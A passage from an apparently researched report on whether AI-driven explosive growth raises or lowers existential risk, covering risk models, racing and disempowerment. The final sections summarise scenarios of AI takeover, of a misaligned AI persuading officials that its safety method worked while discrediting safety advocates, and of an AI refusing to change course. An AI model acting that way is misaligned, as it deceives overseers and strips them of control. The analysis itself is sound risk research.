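Even if no single invention is a black ball, people might handle a rapid series of inventions badly. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that once AI can replace human researchers, it will probably deliver a century of technological progress in less than ten years. To illustrate this, they imagine the century after 1925 compressed into a decade. In that decade, the United States drops an atomic bomb on Hiroshima three months after starting the Manhattan Project. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and "filled with far more risks".

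The danger comes from technology speeding up more than human decision-making does. If everything sped up equally, history would take the same course in less time. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that, for the people making decisions, it would be as if technology had kept its usual pace over the last century while everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Politicians' terms and treaty negotiations would still last years.

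How much this matters depends on whether institutions could speed up too. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite the US Food and Drug Administration, which held a key meeting on Pfizer's Covid vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the agency has to give at least 15 days' public notice. Lawmakers can shorten a notice period, but they can't do much about how long it takes to persuade voters or build trust between hostile governments. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI advisers to help significantly, but officials would still need time to understand the advice and decide whether to believe it.

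Growth would also pay for protection. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite evidence that as incomes rise, societies invest more in safety and war becomes less likely. People who are already comfortable have more to lose from a disaster than they could gain from a little extra income, so they spend a larger share of their income on staying alive. A much richer world could easily afford protective suits for everyone. But the world has to get richer before the danger arises, and money is least useful where institutions are slow, since five times the budget wouldn't cut a treaty negotiation from five years to one.

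MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a burst of technology to raise the yearly risk of a global catastrophe significantly for many years. They do not claim that this makes fast progress worse than slow progress, because the total risk could still be lower if the dangerous period were short enough.

They also distinguish this burst of technology from the industrial explosion they expect to follow, in which automated factories and robots build more of themselves. They say the technology alone would be enough to cause most of the problems on their list. Most of the danger would therefore remain even if output stayed on its old trend, though institutions would have less to deal with. Courts would have no cases about household robots, for example, and labor ministries would face no mass unemployment. But weapons, surveillance and propaganda would still be a problem, because a single government can use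 them while the rest of the economy stays the same.

### Outgrowing everyone else

A country could come to dominate the world without conquering anyone, just by growing much faster than the rest. Suppose it starts with 5% of world output and doubles its economy every year, which is roughly the rate that Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates for a fully automated economy. The other 95% grows at 3% a year. After *t* years the two economies stand at 5 × 2ᵗ and 95 × 1.03ᵗ, and they are equal when

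*t* = ln(95/5) / ln(2/1.03) ≈ 4.4 years.

| Year | Leader's output | Everyone else's | Leader's share | World growth that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 95 | 5% | |
| 1 | 10 | 98 | 9% | 8% |
| 2 | 20 | 101 | 17% | 12% |
| 3 | 40 | 104 | 28% | 19% |
| 4 | 80 | 107 | 43% | 30% |
| 5 | 160 | 110 | 59% | 45% |

World growth does not reach 30% until the fourth year, and by the end of that year the leading country produces 43% of world output. Anyone who wanted to prevent this outcome would have to watch national figures instead of gross world product.

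The calculation assumes that nobody copies the leader. If the others also learned to double their output every year, the shares would stop changing from then on. The leader's share would stay at 17% if this happened after two years, and at 59% if it happened after five.

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers a case in which growth speeds up as an economy gets bigger. The largest economy would then outgrow the others even if every country had the same technology. Smaller countries could respond by trading freely with one another, in effect forming one big economy, so the leader would need more than half of world output to be sure of outgrowing them. Forethought thinks that the United States, which now produces about 25%, could reach that share. Britain's share of world output grew eightfold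 during the Industrial Revolution.

Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a concerted effort to keep its technology from spreading. One objection is that leaving the trading system would hurt any country, since none can make advanced chips alone. Forethought thinks a leader growing that fast might accept a temporary loss. It takes more seriously the objection that the technology would spread. Most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials are outside the United States, so American AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad, and robots that build more robots would soon be at work in many countries. To prevent this, the US government would have to block profitable sales, which would make its own economy smaller.

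A reader of the essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues in a comment that secrets will be much easier to keep once AI systems do the research, because no human employees will know anything worth leaking. This is a good answer to worries about spies but a weaker one to worries about exports, because a rival can still buy a robot and take it apart.

A single company would find it harder to outgrow the rest of the world. In Forethought's example, a company with a temporary monopoly on the best AI acquires $1 trillion of factories and equipment and doubles them every month for nine months. It would then have $512 trillion, compared with about $400 trillion in the rest of the world. Forethought judged this unlikely because it had estimated a doubling time of about a year, but according to a later note on the essay, fast enough doubling is more plausible.

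Whoever got ahead during explosive growth might stay ahead. Normally the leader would eventually reach the limits of technology and the others would catch up. But less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth, and Forethought points out that a country could make its lead permanent by claiming the solar system's resources while it was still dominant.

A larger economy could also bring military superiority. *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a Forethought podcast conversation between Davidson and MacAskill, suggests that twice a rival's GDP could mean a 30-year lead in technology. Economies have recently taken about 30 years to double, so the figure makes sense if the extra output comes from better technology, but not if the larger country has just built twice as many of the same factories.

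Rivals might attack the leader before any of this happens. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that analysts since Thucydides have seen uneven growth, and the resulting shifts in power, as a cause of war. In year two of the table, the leader has only 17% of world output, and the others could probably still defeat it together. By year five they might not be able to, which gives them a reason to attack early.

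AI adds to the danger because governments can't measure a rival's AI ability the way they can count its missiles, so both sides may expect to win. Each may also fear that the other will use AI to find its submarines or build a working missile defense. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such attempts, even by superhuman AI. Rendall and colleagues reply that even an unjustified fear of a first strike can make a state quick to attack in a crisis.

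Growth might also make war less attractive. In the table, everyone else is 16% richer after five years, despite losing most of their share. With so much to gain, most governments would value a guaranteed fifth of the future more than a one-in-five chance of all of it. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China could agree on a split like this before either knows who will win. Rendall and colleagues allow that growth could ease tensions and reduce conflict over scarce resources. But security depends on relative strength, so a country that is 16% richer isn't any safer if its rival's economy is 32 times as large as before.

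In this argument the harm comes from growth itself, or more exactly from a difference in growth, because no one could outgrow anyone else if output stayed on its old trend. The fears about submarines and missile defense would remain even then, because they depend on what AI can do for a military.

### When output no longer depends on people

The people of the leading country might not benefit from its success. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) starts from the claim that governments and markets serve people because voters and consumers push them to and because they can't function without human work. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and companies need workers, whose wages also make them customers. In the United States, labor receives about 60% of GDP, and consumer spending makes up about 70%.

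If AI did the work, most people would lose their wages and their power to strike. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Automated police and soldiers would not refuse orders, so protests would lose much of their force. None of this would require an AI system to plot against anyone, because companies and governments that kept people in charge would fall behind those that didn't.

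Some obvious remedies could make things worse. For example, if the state taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, people would depend on a state that no longer needed them.

In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people stay rich but have less and less say over what the economy does, and rapid GDP growth hides the change. In the worse one, AI businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some people can't afford necessities even though the economy is booming. Kulveit and colleagues regard a permanent loss of influence as an existential catastrophe even if people live comfortably.

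The doubtful step in this argument is the inference that a state will stop serving its citizens once it doesn't need their work. Kulveit and colleagues support it with the example of rentier states, which get much of their income from sources such as oil and tend to be less responsive to their people. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, but its government still needs Norwegians to work and pay taxes, so it doesn't show how a state would behave if it didn't need its citizens.

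Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios show societies heading for disaster without meaningful opposition. Every feedback in them makes matters worse, whereas historically people have organized against technologies, and governments have changed course. Jedlička expects the anticipation of very advanced AI to cause major upheaval before the technology arrives. This is a fair criticism of any claim that disempowerment is the default. But resistance might still fail, and a general strike works only while the economy needs the strikers, so people would have to act before their loss of influence was obvious.

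Whether the danger would remain without explosive growth depends on why output stayed low. If laws kept AI out of workplaces, people would keep their jobs and bargaining power, so the danger would go away too. But the danger would remain if companies adopted AI everywhere and gained little from it. Suppose AI did all paid work for 10% less than people charge. With labor at 60% of output, the direct saving would be a one-time 6% of output, yet wages would almost disappear. AI that could do every job would probably also make explosive growth possible, unless shortages of energy or chips prevented it. Even then, the harm would come from replacing people, and faster growth would be another effect of the same change. Growth matters more as a motive, because the hope of outgrowing competitors is one of the main reasons to replace people.

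### Heat, land and the pursuit of growth

Physical expansion is the clearest case of growth itself causing damage, because machines eventually release all the energy they use as heat. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that if fusion plants produced half as much power as the sunlight that falls on Earth, the planet would warm by about 25°C, not counting any warming from greenhouse gases. People now use energy equal to about 0.01% of that sunlight, so energy use would have to rise 5,000-fold to reach that level. If it grew in step with output, that would take almost 290 years at 3% a year, 32 years at 30%, and a little over 12 years if output doubled annually.

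Exponential growth would leave little time to react. Waste heat from a hundredfold increase in energy use would warm the planet by less than 1°C, but if energy use then doubled every year, warming would reach 25°C in under six more years.

Energy use need not follow output so closely, and solar panels on the ground mostly capture energy that would have warmed the Earth anyway. Industry could also move into space. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, doubt that efficiency would be enough. When a factory becomes more efficient, its owners usually produce more instead of keeping the savings, a pattern economists call the rebound effect. They therefore argue that explosive growth could be catastrophic for the environment even if AI made each product much cleaner. Mines, power plants and factories would also take up land long before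 waste heat became a serious problem.

A government could cap energy use before the planet overheated. But a country with a cap would fall behind one without it, and Binder argues in an interview with Forethought that competition makes such restraint unstable. Overheating could threaten everyone's survival only if something else had first left nobody able to enforce a limit.

O'Neill and colleagues belong to the post-growth school, which rejects GDP growth as a goal for wealthy countries. They argue more broadly that AI is much more dangerous in an economy that seeks endless growth than in one that aims at enough for everyone within environmental limits. In their view, competition, profit and speed work against safety, and people would in effect be training AI to pursue exponential growth. They propose capping resource use, treating AI as a commons, and favoring AI tools over AI that acts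 on its own.

O'Neill and colleagues make a strong point about competition, and MacAskill and Moorhouse share the worry that growth would reward whoever took the most shortcuts. The point about training is much weaker, because developers train AI on tasks such as writing code, and O'Neill and colleagues don't explain how a country's economic goals would become the system's goals. Growth also isn't the only reason to race. Fear of a German bomb drove much of the Manhattan Project, and a country that gave up growth but still had armed rivals would have the same kind of reason to build dangerous AI.

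Unlike the overheating problem, this danger would remain even if output stayed on trend, because the harm comes from seeking growth. A company hoping for enormous profits could rush out an unsafe system and lose control of it in a year when the world economy grew by 3%.

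## Risk models: whether faster growth raises or lowers total risk

Slower growth may not be safer, even if growth creates new dangers. The world already has thousands of nuclear warheads and laboratories that can alter viruses. If the economy grew more slowly, people would face these dangers for longer before they developed better protection or became rich enough to pay for it. Several economists have tried to work out whether this longer exposure adds more risk than slower growth avoids.

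They start from the hazard rate, *δ*, which is the chance of existential catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. Adding up the hazard rate over all future time gives the cumulative risk:

*X* = ∫ *δ*(*t*) d*t*.

If the cumulative risk is *X*, the chance that humanity never suffers such a catastrophe is e^(−*X*). When *X* is small, it is close to the chance of catastrophe. For example, a cumulative risk of 0.1 means a 9.5% chance of catastrophe. At *X* = 1 that chance is 63%, and if *X* is infinite, catastrophe is eventually certain.

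Any constant hazard rate above zero adds up to infinity over time. At 0.1% a year, humanity would have a 90% chance of surviving a century, but only a 37% chance of surviving a thousand years and less than a 0.01% chance of surviving ten thousand. Lasting survival therefore requires the hazard rate to fall toward zero fast enough for the sum to stay finite.

The effect of speed depends on where the hazard comes from. State risk continues for as long as the world stays at a given level of technology, like the risk of nuclear war between countries that keep arsenals. Transition risk comes from the act of introducing a new technology, like switching on an AI system whose behavior nobody can predict. If *A* is the level of technology and d*A*/d*t* is how fast it advances, simple formulas for the two are

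state risk: *δ* = *f*(*A*)

transition risk: *δ* = *f*(*A*) × (d*A*/d*t*)^*ζ*.

The exponent *ζ* (zeta) measures how sharply the danger rises with how fast technologies are introduced. Doubling that speed makes each year twice as dangerous if *ζ* is 1, and four times as dangerous if *ζ* is 2.

### Less time at each dangerous level

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, begin with a world that has only state risk. They add up the hazard by level of technology instead of by year. The world takes d*A* ÷ (d*A*/d*t*) years to pass through a small step d*A*, so the cumulative risk is

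*X* = ∫ *f*(*A*) ÷ (d*A*/d*t*) d*A*.

Speed is now in the denominator because faster progress shortens the time the world spends at each dangerous level of technology without changing the risk per year at that level. If technology advances twice as fast at every level, cumulative risk halves. The only exception is when *X* is infinite. Catastrophe is then certain, so an acceleration can't make it more likely, and a permanent acceleration might make *X* finite.

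Suppose the hazard rate is 0.1% a year for the next 20 years of technological progress, 0.4% for the 50 years after that, and negligible from then on. Cumulative risk is 0.02 + 0.20 = 0.22, a 20% chance of catastrophe. If progress is twice as fast, each period lasts half as long and cumulative risk falls to 0.11, about a 10% chance. But the 0.4% period then starts after 10 years instead of 20, so the risk over the next two decades rises from 2% to 5%. People living through the acceleration would be right to see more danger within their own lifetimes. In slides from January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology down. This reverses the usual view that slowing down is a sacrifice for the distant future.

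A boom followed by a return to the old path exposes the world to more advanced technology for a while without getting it through the dangerous period any sooner. This raises cumulative risk if more advanced technology is more dangerous.

Stopping growth altogether is the worst policy in this model, because the hazard rate then stays above zero forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. The hazard rate might have been much lower then, but people would have to live through the last century's nuclear standoffs and dirty industrialization again, and enough repetitions would presumably end in catastrophe.

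### Richer societies pay for more safety

This result gives no reason to expect that advanced technology will ever be safe. If every new level of technology is more dangerous than the last, *X* is infinite and speed makes no difference. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add a second mechanism, people's tendency to spend more on protection as they get richer.

In the extended model, a planner decides each year what fraction *x* of potential output people consume. The rest goes to safety, either as direct spending or as output that people give up by banning risky technologies. The hazard rate is

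*δ* = *d* × *A*^*α* × *x*^*β*,

where *d* is a constant, *α* measures how much technology adds to the danger, and *β* measures how much restraint reduces it. They assume that *β* is larger than *α*. Otherwise people could never lower the hazard by putting all the gains from new technology into safety, and only an endless fall in consumption would avert catastrophe.

At first the planner spends nothing on safety, and the hazard rate rises along with technology. Later, as extra consumption becomes less valuable, the planner spends a growing share of output on safety and the hazard rate falls. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern that some of them expect in inequality and pollution.

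Whether the hazard rate falls fast enough depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with the coefficient of relative risk aversion. When the coefficient is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being (logarithmic or "log" utility). When it is above 1, well-being approaches a ceiling as consumption grows. In this model, humanity has a chance of lasting survival only if the coefficient is above 1, and most empirical estimates are.

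Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate the curve with a coefficient of 1.5 and technology that grows by 2% a year. Year 0 is 1949, and they choose the other values so that the hazard rate is about 0.1% a year now and begins to fall around 2049. In this simulation, the chance of survival from today onward is about 65%. A sudden jump in technology equal to ten years of progress raises that chance by 0.7 percentage points.

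If technology advanced ten times as fast at every level in this simulation, the formula would cut cumulative risk from 0.43 to 0.043 or less, raising the chance of survival from 65% to at least 96%. The second channel would help further, since people who expect a much richer future have more reason to protect it now. Taken literally, the model implies that explosive growth would be one of the best things that could happen for human survival.

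In the simulation's long run, consumption keeps growing, but its share of potential output shrinks by about 1.2% a year, halving every 58 years. People eventually devote nearly everything they could produce to staying alive. The hazard rate falls by only 0.4% a year, and more than nine-tenths of the cumulative risk comes after that rate peaks. Even growth that never stopped could be fatal if it were too slow. With the simulation's values, survival is impossible unless technology eventually grows faster than the fifth power of time.

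An earlier version of the model linked the hazard to consumption. The philosopher David Thorstad objected that new technology, not consumption, plausibly drives the most worrying risks, according to *Summary*, a forum digest of his paper. The 2024 version addresses this objection by making the hazard rise with technology. It still assumes that spending can always offset the rise, and nobody has evidence that this holds for technologies that don't exist yet.

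### Where the result fails

Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge three limits. The first concerns protection that doesn't speed up with technology. Suppose the hazard rate is *A* × *x*, where *A* is technology and *x* now falls as 1/(1 + *t*)² because safety measures improve on a fixed schedule, however fast technology moves. If technology grows as (1 + *t*)^*k*, cumulative risk is 1/(1 − *k*) for any *k* below 1. Raising *k* from 0.5 to 0.8 increases cumulative risk from 2 to 5, which cuts the chance of survival from 14% to 0.7%. At *k* = 1 or more, catastrophe is certain.

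This formalizes the earlier worry about institutions that stay at human speed. The proof that faster growth is safe holds only if everything that affects the hazard speeds up together, which probably would not happen in an AI-driven growth explosion.

The second limit is bad policy, because the wealth channel works only if someone with authority over the whole world weighs consumption against safety and acts on the result. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Shulman and Thornley, who argue that real policy on existential risk is far from optimal even for people who care little about the distant future. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think slowing technology lowers cumulative risk only if the policy failure is severe and lasting enough to outweigh the benefits of growth. They also warn against treating their model as an argument for deregulation, because one of the main ways growth lowers risk in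 the model is by bringing strict regulation sooner.

The third limit is transition risk. Each step d*A* adds *f*(*A*) × (d*A*/d*t*)^(*ζ* − 1) to cumulative risk, so the effect of speed depends on whether *ζ* is above or below 1. If *ζ* is 1, speed has no effect. For example, drawing balls from Bostrom's urn twice as fast doubles the danger per year but halves the number of years. Only stopping the draws would avoid this risk, and stopping would be the safest policy if all risk came from transitions. If *ζ* is above 1, faster progress is more dangerous, as it would be if several new technologies at once overwhelmed institutions that could have handled them one at a time.

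A good policy response can raise this threshold. Once people are spending on safety, a brief acceleration lowers transition risk in the model as long as *ζ* is below 1 + *β*/(*γ* − 1), where *γ* is the coefficient of risk aversion. With the values in the simulation, the threshold is 5. A threshold this high depends on safety measures that cover additional experiments at no extra cost, such as testing wastewater for new viruses. Protective equipment, by contrast, has to be bought for every laboratory. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that the model is not a thorough study of transition risk.

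*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, revised December 2025) concludes that the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth improves both consumption and safety.

2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a post on a business blog, interprets the revision as a general case against slowing down and tells executives that they can outrun risk. But a passage it quotes from the revision makes a narrower claim. If transition risk rises more than proportionally with speed, the safest growth rate can be finite, though it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk. A safest rate above zero is a reason not to stop growth, but it is not a reason to grow as fast as possible.

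### An illustration with both kinds of risk

The following numbers are an illustration, not an estimate. Let *s* be the speed of technological progress compared with today, and let cumulative risk be

*X* = *a*/*s* + *b* × *s*.

The first term, *a*/*s*, is state risk, which shrinks as speed increases because the world spends less time at each level. The second, *bs*, is transition risk with *ζ* = 2. The danger per year rises with the square of speed and the number of years is inversely proportional to speed, so total transition risk is proportional to *s*. With *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.025, cumulative risk is 0.125 at today's speed (*s* = 1). It is lowest, at 0.10, when *s* = √(*a*/*b*) = 2 and the two terms are equal. At ten times today's speed it is 0.26, which gives a 23% chance of catastrophe, compared with 12% at today's speed.

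If output grows in step with technology, doubling the speed of progress means growth of about 6% a year, and a tenfold increase means about 30%, the usual threshold for explosive growth. In this example, moderate acceleration lowers the risk, while explosive growth more than doubles it. Any speed between today's and *a*/*b* = 4 times today's is at least as safe as the present one.

The conclusion is very sensitive to the exponent. The table keeps *a* and *b* the same and changes only *ζ*:

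| Speed | Approximate growth | *X* if *ζ* = 1 | *X* if *ζ* = 1.5 | *X* if *ζ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 1.5% | 0.225 | 0.218 | 0.213 |
| Today's | 3% | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 2 times | 6% | 0.075 | 0.085 | 0.100 |
| 4 times | 12% | 0.050 | 0.075 | 0.125 |
| 10 times | 30% | 0.035 | 0.089 | 0.260 |

At *ζ* = 1.5, even explosive growth is safer than today's pace, though not as safe as growth of 12%. The balance between the two kinds of risk matters just as much. If *a* were 0.025 and *b* were 0.1, the safest speed at *ζ* = 2 would be half of today's, so slowing down would be the right policy. Nobody has measured *a*, *b* or *ζ*, and there have been no existential catastrophes to measure them from. The models therefore can't show whether explosive growth would raise total risk. They do show that growth need not be dangerous just because new technologies are, or safe just because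 it has made people safer so far.

### How much risk growth is worth

Even if faster growth raises the risk, people might want it, just as they accept some danger to travel by car. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how large a risk of extinction would be worth taking for AI-driven growth.

In the simpler of two models, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, and each year of using it brings a 1% chance of human extinction. Jones says openly that the risk figure is made up. A planner chooses how many years to use the AI, after which people keep whatever level of consumption they have reached. One more year is worth it as long as

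*δ* × *v* ≤ *g*,

where *δ* is the yearly risk, *g* is the growth rate and *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States *v* is about 6, because people's choices imply that a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000. With *g* at 10% and *δ* at 1%, the planner should continue until *v* reaches 10.

How long that takes depends on risk aversion. Under log utility, *v* rises so slowly that consumption has to grow 55-fold before *v* reaches 10, so the planner runs the AI for 40 years and accepts a one-in-three chance of human extinction. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, *v* reaches 10 when consumption is only 57% higher, so the planner stops after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%. A coefficient of 3 roughly halves both the time and the risk. At 1.5, the value in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation,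 Jones's formula gives about eight years and a risk of 8%.

The log-utility planner's choice is also very sensitive to the yearly risk. At 2% instead of 1%, the risk outweighs the benefit even in the first year, so the planner never turns the AI on.

Growth of 10% is well short of explosive, but faster growth would hardly change how much total risk a cautious planner should accept. At a coefficient of 2, raising *g* from 10% to 30% increases the total risk worth taking from 4.4% to only 4.8%. With that coefficient, life today is worth 6 units of well-being on Jones's scale, life with infinite consumption is worth 7, and extinction is worth 0.

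The second model replaces the yearly hazard with a single gamble at the moment people adopt AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table shows the largest chance of extinction that the planner would accept in exchange for different benefits:

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
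| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The last column shows the major exception to the planner's caution. If AI also cured enough diseases to double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, even a very risk-averse planner would accept a more than one in four chance of extinction. Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does, and Jones describes them as being in the same units as existential risk.

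When Jones lowers the discount rate until later generations count almost as much as the present one, the acceptable risk in the infinite-consumption case with a coefficient of 3 falls to 0.9% without medical progress but rises to 91% with it. One reason is that the model adds up well-being across everyone who ever lives and treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Jones notes that many people would reject that equivalence. For those who do, the last column is much less reliable, since extinction also ends everything that people might have built or discovered later.

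Both of Jones's models assume that a world without AI has no risk of extinction. If the background hazard is instead 0.1% a year, then 40 years without AI carry a risk of about 4%, nearly the same as the risk from AI that a planner with a risk-aversion coefficient of 2 would accept. The planner would then have to weigh the risk from AI against the background risk, which AI might reduce.

### Racing

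No planner controls AI development. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies competing to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each company divides its resources between speed, which raises its chance of coming first, and safety, which lowers the chance that AGI causes a catastrophe. In the model, as the number of companies grows, each devotes a larger share to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

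Above a certain number of competitors, companies keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. A catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win, according to an account of the work from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026).

Suppose, for illustration, that AGI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe in which every company loses 1,000, and otherwise earns the winner 100. A company with no rivals would expect to lose 0.2 × 1,000 − 0.8 × 100 = 120, so it would not build AGI. If nine rivals are going to build it anyway, the company's expected loss is 200 if it stays out and 192 if it joins with a one-in-ten chance of winning. It therefore joins, as long as taking part costs it little and adds little to the danger.

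Racing changes the answers to both earlier questions. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, wealth brings safety because someone gives up consumption to protect everyone. A company in a race gets only a small part of the benefit of that protection and falls behind its rivals if it spends on safety. Jones's cautious planner would also reject gambles that each racing company accepts. The Harris School suggests this may explain why some AI leaders call for regulation while investing billions in faster development, since common rules would let them slow down without losing.

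In the race model, giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes AGI more dangerous depends on how many companies are competing. With few competitors, extra resources can make AGI safer because companies spend part of them on safety. With many, the extra resources intensify the race. Limits on computing power could therefore increase the danger when there are few companies and reduce it when there are many. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a company can make everyone safer by credibly committing to a slower pace, because its rivals then slow down too, and that a cautious public project could have a similar effect.

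In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) conclude, much as Jones does, that a planner with realistic risk aversion would pay a great deal to reduce the risk of extinction and might give up AI that can do all human work if the risk couldn't be brought to zero. But they point out that a few political leaders and heads of AI companies will probably make the real decision, and these people may be unusually willing to gamble or may feel that competitors leave them no choice. Humanity would then act as if it were much less cautious than the average person, or even liked risk. In Jones's table, that would mean acting on the first row although most people's preferences belong in the second or third.

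### What the models leave out

Most of these models treat catastrophe as a chance event that does all its harm at once. Each year, people either survive with all their options intact or suffer the full loss. This assumption fits a nuclear war or an engineered plague fairly well, but it fits a gradual loss of control to AI badly, because the point of no return could come long before the harm.

Growiec and Prettner come closest to including such a delay. They measure from the point when AI takes over the main decisions, and extinction can follow at once or much later. For example, an AI might provide everything people need only until it discovers how to produce what it values without also producing things like breathable air. Or it might pursue growth whose side effects slowly add to the hazard, and refuse to change course when people notice. The Kuznets curve can then fail even in a very rich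 world, because the AI decides how much to spend on safety. If its goals were fixed before the danger became clear, it may spend nothing.

Their account also puts the takeover before the growth explosion, but by assumption. They argue that the economy can't grow explosively while people are in charge, because people make decisions too slowly, so only an AI takeover could set off an explosion. This claim is too strong, as the earlier calculation with 1% of tasks left to people showed.

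Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, questions another assumption, that an AI with the wrong goals would destroy humanity once it could. A powerful AI that wanted resources might do better by taxing people than by taking everything they have, much as a dictator who expects to stay in power has reason to keep the economy productive. In Thompson's model, the worst outcome requires an AI that people can't punish or escape and that cares only about the near term. But the argument depends on human work being worth something to the AI. Machines that could do every job more cheaply than people would remove the AI's motive to keep them productive, and would also make explosive growth possible. Permanent rule by an AI that taxed people might itself count as an existential catastrophe.

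All of the models in which growth makes people safer depend on people still being in control when the wealth arrives. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, the planner doesn't begin to sacrifice consumption for safety until around 2049. If people lost control of AI in 2040, with world output still growing at 3% a year, the hazard rate would show no catastrophe at that date, and the heavy safety spending behind the model's optimistic result would never begin.

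## Scenario arguments: whether control could be lost before growth speeds up

People could lose control of AI in a year of ordinary economic growth only if it gained dangerous abilities early and those abilities took effect quickly. Growth models don't estimate when either would happen, so the debate about which would come first relies mostly on scenarios. The case for an early loss of control comes mainly from Kokotajlo and builds on this report's earlier comparison of abilities and delays.

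### Two sets of abilities and two delays

Suppose AI becomes able to transform the economy in 2030 and able to escape human control in 2033. People reach the point of no return two years after that, in 2035. Which event comes first depends on how quickly companies put the 2030 technology to work:

| Delay before growth explodes | Growth explosion | Delay before the point of no return | Point of no return | Which comes first |
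|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 2033 | 2 years | 2035 | Growth, by two years |
| 5 years | 2035 | 2 years | 2035 | Both in the same year |
| 8 years | 2038 | 2 years | 2035 | Loss of control, by three years |
| 8 years | 2038 | 6 years | 2039 | Growth, by one year |

In the third row, people lose control before explosive growth begins, even though AI becomes able to transform the economy three years before it becomes able to threaten anyone. In the last row, stronger defenses delay the loss of control by four years, and explosive growth comes first again.

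Faster AI progress makes it more likely that people would lose control before growth speeds up, unless AI also shortens the deployment lag. If AI needed one year instead of three to get from the economic abilities to the dangerous ones, every point of no return in the table would come two years earlier, while new factories would take as long to build as before. The first row would become a tie, and people would lose control first in all the others.

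A simple example illustrates Kokotajlo's point that the two events are unlikely to coincide. If the gap between their dates follows a bell curve centered on zero, with a standard deviation of four years, there is only about a 20% chance that they fall within a year of each other. There is about a 40% chance that growth speeds up more than a year before control is lost, and the same chance that control is lost more than a year before growth speeds up.

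Kokotajlo also argues that if AI's strategically important skills all arrive together, the change will be too sudden for growth statistics to give any useful warning. If they arrive separately, he argues, the skills that speed up the economy could come before or after the ones that end human control. This leaves out the possibility that they arrive in a predictable order, with the profitable ones first, which is roughly what Christiano expects.

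### Routes to an early loss of control

Kokotajlo lists eight kinds of scenario in which people lose control before growth speeds up, and adds a ninth category for those he hasn't thought of. In two of them, AI improves too fast for the economy to keep up. In one, AI gains nearly all its important skills together and soon does everything well and cheaply. In the other, research tools keep producing better research tools, so laboratories are several generations ahead by the time companies have deployed the first. If a tool took three years to spread through the economy and AI's abilities doubled every six months, laboratories would have systems 64 times as capable by the time the tool affected growth.

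Both scenarios require AI to take over AI research well before it takes over most other work. Davidson expected this in *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*. He thought that by the time AI could readily do 20% of the tasks in the world economy, it could do more than 20% of AI research, which would speed up AI further. The scenarios also require research to keep accelerating without waiting for many new chips. In the growth models described earlier, software research is almost exactly on the borderline of being able to do this.

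A political or military takeover could come early if the skills for gaining power are easier to develop than the skills for speeding up a whole economy. It might also take less time, because faster world growth requires designing and testing new products and robots, building factories, and competing with established companies that paid for their factories long ago. Kokotajlo notes that wars are often quicker, and cites the Spanish conquest of Mexico, which took two years. Such a takeover depends on AI having goals that conflict with people's, finding people or machines to act for it, and facing opponents who lack AI of similar strength.

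An AI system with harmful goals might not need to seize power, because its position would improve over time if people left it alone. Suppose the method that developers used to make it safe had failed. The system would only have to persuade officials that the method had worked and that the people asking for more safeguards were too anxious. Kokotajlo expects that many respected people would already be saying both things. Rival AI systems might expose the deception, but he suggests that all systems with harmful goals would benefit from discrediting human safety advocates. This route depends on officials having no independent way to test the system and no AI they can trust to help them.

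People could bring about the same outcome with AI that has no goals of its own. A company or government that dismissed the danger might use its latest systems to win the public argument. This would be a point of no return only if the people in charge were both powerful and almost impossible to persuade. AI persuasion tools could also wreck public debate, as in the earlier example, but only if AI were much better at misleading people than at helping them check what they read.

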